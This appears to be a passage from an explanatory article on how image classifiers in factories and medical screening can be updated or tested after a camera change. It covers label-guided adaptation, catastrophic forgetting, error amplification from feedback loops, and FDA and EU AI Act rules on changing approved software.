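
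Their other remedy is to reserve some labels for regular checks and ask for more labels if the answers are surprising. In a simple simulation with one abrupt change, a system with such checks found the best available classifier within ten batches in 92% of runs, using at most 120 labels. A harder simulation had 300 hidden groups of pictures and repeated changes. With 100 labels, the system recovered within ten batches in only 64% to 80% of runs, depending on the change. With 160 labels and different settings, it did so in 89% to 93%.

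### When an update helps one batch and harms the next

Zhang and colleagues also tested when a system should use an update. One of their updating methods recalculates a network's normalisation statistics for each batch, then averages its predictions for each picture and a mirrored copy. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, this worked well when the styles arrived one at a time or mixed together. When the pictures arrived sorted by class, accuracy fell to 22.6%, compared with 50.9% for the unchanged network. The tray of only cracked parts described earlier is a similar case.

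Their system, PORTAL, uses a few human labels per batch to choose between the unchanged network and its updated versions:

1. Every version classifies the batch before anyone labels a picture.
2. A person labels a picture on which the versions disagree. That one label shows which versions were right.
3. PORTAL updates its estimate of each version's accuracy. It stops asking when the remaining labels couldn't change the choice, or when the possible gain is too small to justify another label.
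4. The version with the highest estimate classifies the pictures set aside for use.

On the sorted pictures, PORTAL reached 51.3%. It avoided the damage but did hardly any better than leaving the network alone.

The next table comes from tests that fixed the updated version in advance and varied only when the system used it. It shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with never using the updated version. The exact rule for deciding when to use it differed between tests.

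| Collection | Always use the update | Use it when labels favour it |
|---|---|---|
| VLCS | −11.3 | −0.4 |
| PACS | −5.8 | +2.3 |
| ImageNet-C | +1.4 | +0.6 |

Checking each batch prevented nearly all the harm on VLCS and turned a loss into a gain on PACS. On ImageNet-C, where the update usually helped, checking lost more than half of the gain, although a version that used three extra labels per batch to make the choice kept about 73% of it. A permanent camera change is closer to the ImageNet-C case, because the camera alters every picture and a good update should keep working. The factory would have more reason to check each batch if the mix of parts varied a lot.

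A small number of labels may not be enough to identify the better version. In one comparison between two sets of predictions, 75 randomly chosen labels left a 24% to 39% chance of picking the worse one. An update that helps now may also reduce accuracy later. In another test, keeping an update raised accuracy on the current batch by 0.23 points but lowered it on the next by 0.20.

The labels were more useful for training than for choosing between versions of the network. When Zhang and colleagues used about 393 labels per stream both to train a new final layer for the PACS network and to choose between versions, accuracy rose from 59.7% to 72.6%. Always using the newly trained version would have given 73.0%, so the gain in this test came from the training, and choosing between versions added nothing.

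### Forgetting a camera that is still in use

Catastrophic forgetting still matters if a factory with ten production lines replaces one camera and keeps nine. For example, the simple program that rejects burnt parts needs a cutoff of 117 on the old cameras and 106 on the new one, which collects less light. If an engineer lowers the cutoff to 106 for all the cameras, the program will pass burnt parts that have pixel values between 106 and 117 on the old ones.

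The cause is the same in a network. If all the training pictures for an update come from the new camera, the loss doesn't penalize changes that cause mistakes on pictures from the old cameras.

Suppose each line inspects 1,000 parts a day, and the classifier is 98% accurate on the nine old cameras and 90% accurate on the new one. It makes 9 × 20 + 100 = 280 mistakes a day. If an update raises accuracy to 97% on the new camera but lowers it to 96% on the old ones, the total rises to 9 × 40 + 30 = 390. Engineers who test the update only on the new camera will see 70 fewer mistakes there and miss the 180 extra ones on the old cameras.

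*An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (2020) criticises judging updates only by overall performance, because an update that improves a model on average can introduce new errors that disrupt the people and systems relying on it. Engineers can check for such errors by counting, for each camera, the parts that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong.

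A factory can keep a separate copy of its classifier for each type of camera, instead of training one classifier on old and new pictures together. This is harder for an app that runs on thousands of kinds of phone, because few kinds would have enough labelled pictures to train their own copy.

### Learning from labels that the model has influenced

A model can also affect what people later record as the truth. Adam and colleagues give the example of a model that wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care will die. Doctors move the patient to palliative care, the patient dies, and the hospital's records appear to confirm the prediction. Retraining the model on those records reinforces its mistake, which Adam and colleagues call error amplification.

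It could happen in the factory if nobody examines any parts. The factory scraps the 30 flagged parts and records them as defective, then ships the other 970 and records them as sound. These records always match the classifier's predictions, so its measured accuracy is 100%. Its true accuracy is 96%, because 10 of the scrapped parts were sound and 30 of the shipped parts were defective. Retraining on the records would teach it to repeat those 40 mistakes.

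Adam and colleagues simulated error amplification with hospital records, using networks that predict whether a patient will die within 48 hours. They trained the networks on records from before 1999, then updated them year by year through 2019. They mostly assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm led to a recorded death.

Several design choices affected how fast the networks got worse. The decision threshold with the best initial F1 score gave false alarms for 19% of the patients who would have survived. A stricter threshold, which reduced this to 9%, led to better predictions in most later years. When false alarms were common, large networks deteriorated faster than a simple model because they could fit the wrong labels more closely. Frequent updates did little extra harm if the engineers kept all the old data, but considerably more if they discarded it as new data arrived.

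That last finding complicates the decision about whether to keep the old pictures after a camera change. If the factory adds its 1,000 new labels, 40 of them wrong, to 10,000 correct old ones, only about 0.4% of the training labels are wrong. If it drops the old pictures because they came from a different camera, 4% of the labels are wrong.

Software is not very good at finding the wrong labels afterwards. In a test on credit records, none of the three methods that Adam and colleagues tried did better than chance at finding labels corrupted in this way. The most effective remedy in the hospital simulation was to exclude from the training data every new case that the current model had classified as positive. For the factory, this would mean training on rejected parts only after someone had examined them.

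Human corrections also helped. A network did better with a 20% false-alarm rate when people corrected a random half of the false alarms than with a stricter threshold that lowered the rate to 10% without corrections. Both approaches left the same number of wrong labels at first, but the random corrections fixed some of the model's most confident mistakes.

These simulations used tables of measurements, not images. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), which includes experiments with image classifiers, found that retraining a model on data that contains its own outputs can make it more useful while also amplifying its biases. The amplification stays within limits if the model remains well calibrated. A new camera often worsens calibration, so a factory may not have that protection.

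A correct prediction can distort the records as well. If a model correctly warns that a patient is in danger and treatment saves the patient, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) analyses how updating a risk score that already guides treatment can make its probabilities wrong. The problem is easier to handle in a factory than in a hospital, because an inspector can examine a scrapped part, but nobody can find out what would have happened to a patient under different treatment.

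An attacker who can supply pictures or answers to a model that keeps updating can also misdirect it deliberately.

### Screening software approved for named cameras

In medicine, a developer may not be free to adapt a classifier even when the labels are good. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised at least four programs that check retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, and it limits each of the four to particular cameras.

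| Program | Authorisation | Cameras |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR v2.3 | June 2022 | Topcon NW400 |
| EyeArt v2.2.0 | June 2023 | Canon CR-2 AF, Canon CR-2 Plus AF, Topcon NW400 |
| AEYE-DS | April 2024 | Topcon NW400, Optomed Aurora |
| iPredict-DR | July 2026 | iCare DRSplus |

Digital Diagnostics now calls its IDx-DR software LumineticsCore. Under the special rules for this type of software, which Innolitics reproduces from FDA files, makers must provide clinical data on how much the results vary with the camera and the user. They must also have a protocol that describes what size of technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

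Adding a camera can therefore require a new clinical study. AEYE Health ran two for the handheld Aurora camera, with 317 and 362 participants, according to the FDA's 2024 clearance of AEYE-DS. The program detected 92% and 93% of the people whom graders identified from retinal photographs as having more than mild disease.

Eyenuk's *EyeArt 510(k) Summary (K223357)* (2023) describes a study that is close to an ideal test of a camera change, because the same people were photographed with both types of camera. Eyenuk enrolled 246 people and analysed accuracy on 336 eyes from 171 of them. The update changed how the program checks image quality, but Eyenuk lists no change to the algorithms that detect disease.

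| More than mild disease | Canon cameras | Topcon camera |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased eyes detected | 95.9% (70 of 73) | 94.4% (68 of 72) |
| Healthy or mildly affected eyes correctly cleared | 86.4% (216 of 250) | 91.1% (226 of 248) |

The program worked about as well on the added camera, a Topcon, as on the old ones. But the estimate of its detection rate on the Topcon is based on only 72 diseased eyes and has a 95% confidence interval of 88% to 99%, so the rate could still be several percentage points lower than on the old cameras.

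A classifier can give different results for the same eye even when the cameras are the same model. In a small test of iPredict-DR, three operators photographed the same eyes using two identical DRSplus units. The overall agreement between the three results was 91%, according to the FDA's 2026 clearance of iPredict-DR. Some of the differences may come from how the operators took the pictures.

### What the FDA allows developers to change

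Since the law changed in 2022, the FDA has been able to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The maker describes future changes in the plan, and changes that follow it need no new application. The agency's final guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that the guidance is not binding.

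A plan could cover a new camera. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that a plan may include compatibility with additional inputs, and must state whether updates are automatic or manual and whether every site gets the same update. For example, a maker might propose to add retinal cameras above a certain resolution, photograph 300 patients with each camera, and release the update only if the program detects at least 90% of diseased eyes. The plan doesn't authorise the use of a camera that fails this test.

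Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had such a plan. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists no authorised plan for EyeArt v2.2.0 or iPredict-DR.

The FDA does not prohibit devices that keep learning in use, but it had not authorised any by late 2024, according to an official quoted by Healthcare Dive. The regulation defining retinal screening software refers to "an adaptive algorithm", so a regulation's wording does not reliably show whether a product learns from new patients.

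### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach. It classifies AI in many medical devices as high-risk. Under Article 15, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn in use must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, the problem Adam and colleagues studied. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the legal requirements. Changes that the developer specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

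As of late 2026, these requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted would apply them from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing a delay until August 2028. Existing EU medical device rules apply in the meantime. A classifier that only sorts metal parts for quality would generally not count as high-risk.

### A fixed model tested on each camera

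A simpler policy is to leave the classifier unchanged and test it on every new camera before use. Every site then runs the same version, so engineers can trace an error and correct it everywhere. Because the classifier isn't retrained, new data can't reduce its accuracy on old cameras, and it can't learn from records that it has distorted. Eyenuk's study shows that a program can pass such a test on an additional camera.

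But a test can't repair a classifier that fails it. The retinal system described earlier, for example, needed new labels and retraining after a change of scanner. A test also takes time, during which a clinic can't use the software with its new camera. The FDA took more than seven months, from November 2022 to June 2023, to clear Eyenuk's application, and the clinical study came before that. Passing a test once also doesn't protect against a later software update or a lens that slips out of focus, so a fixed classifier still needs regular audits.

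The better policy for most factories and hospitals is to keep the classifier in use fixed while engineers retrain a copy. They can then test the copy on labelled pictures from every camera still in use and release it if it passes. The engineers can still use people's answers for retraining, but each answer doesn't immediately change the classifier in use. The classifier adapts more slowly this way, which matters if conditions change within hours.

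A random test set may contain too few defective parts to measure the detection rate well. The factory can add known defective parts from storage and photograph them with the new camera. It should report the results for these parts separately, because they may not have the same kinds of defect as current parts.
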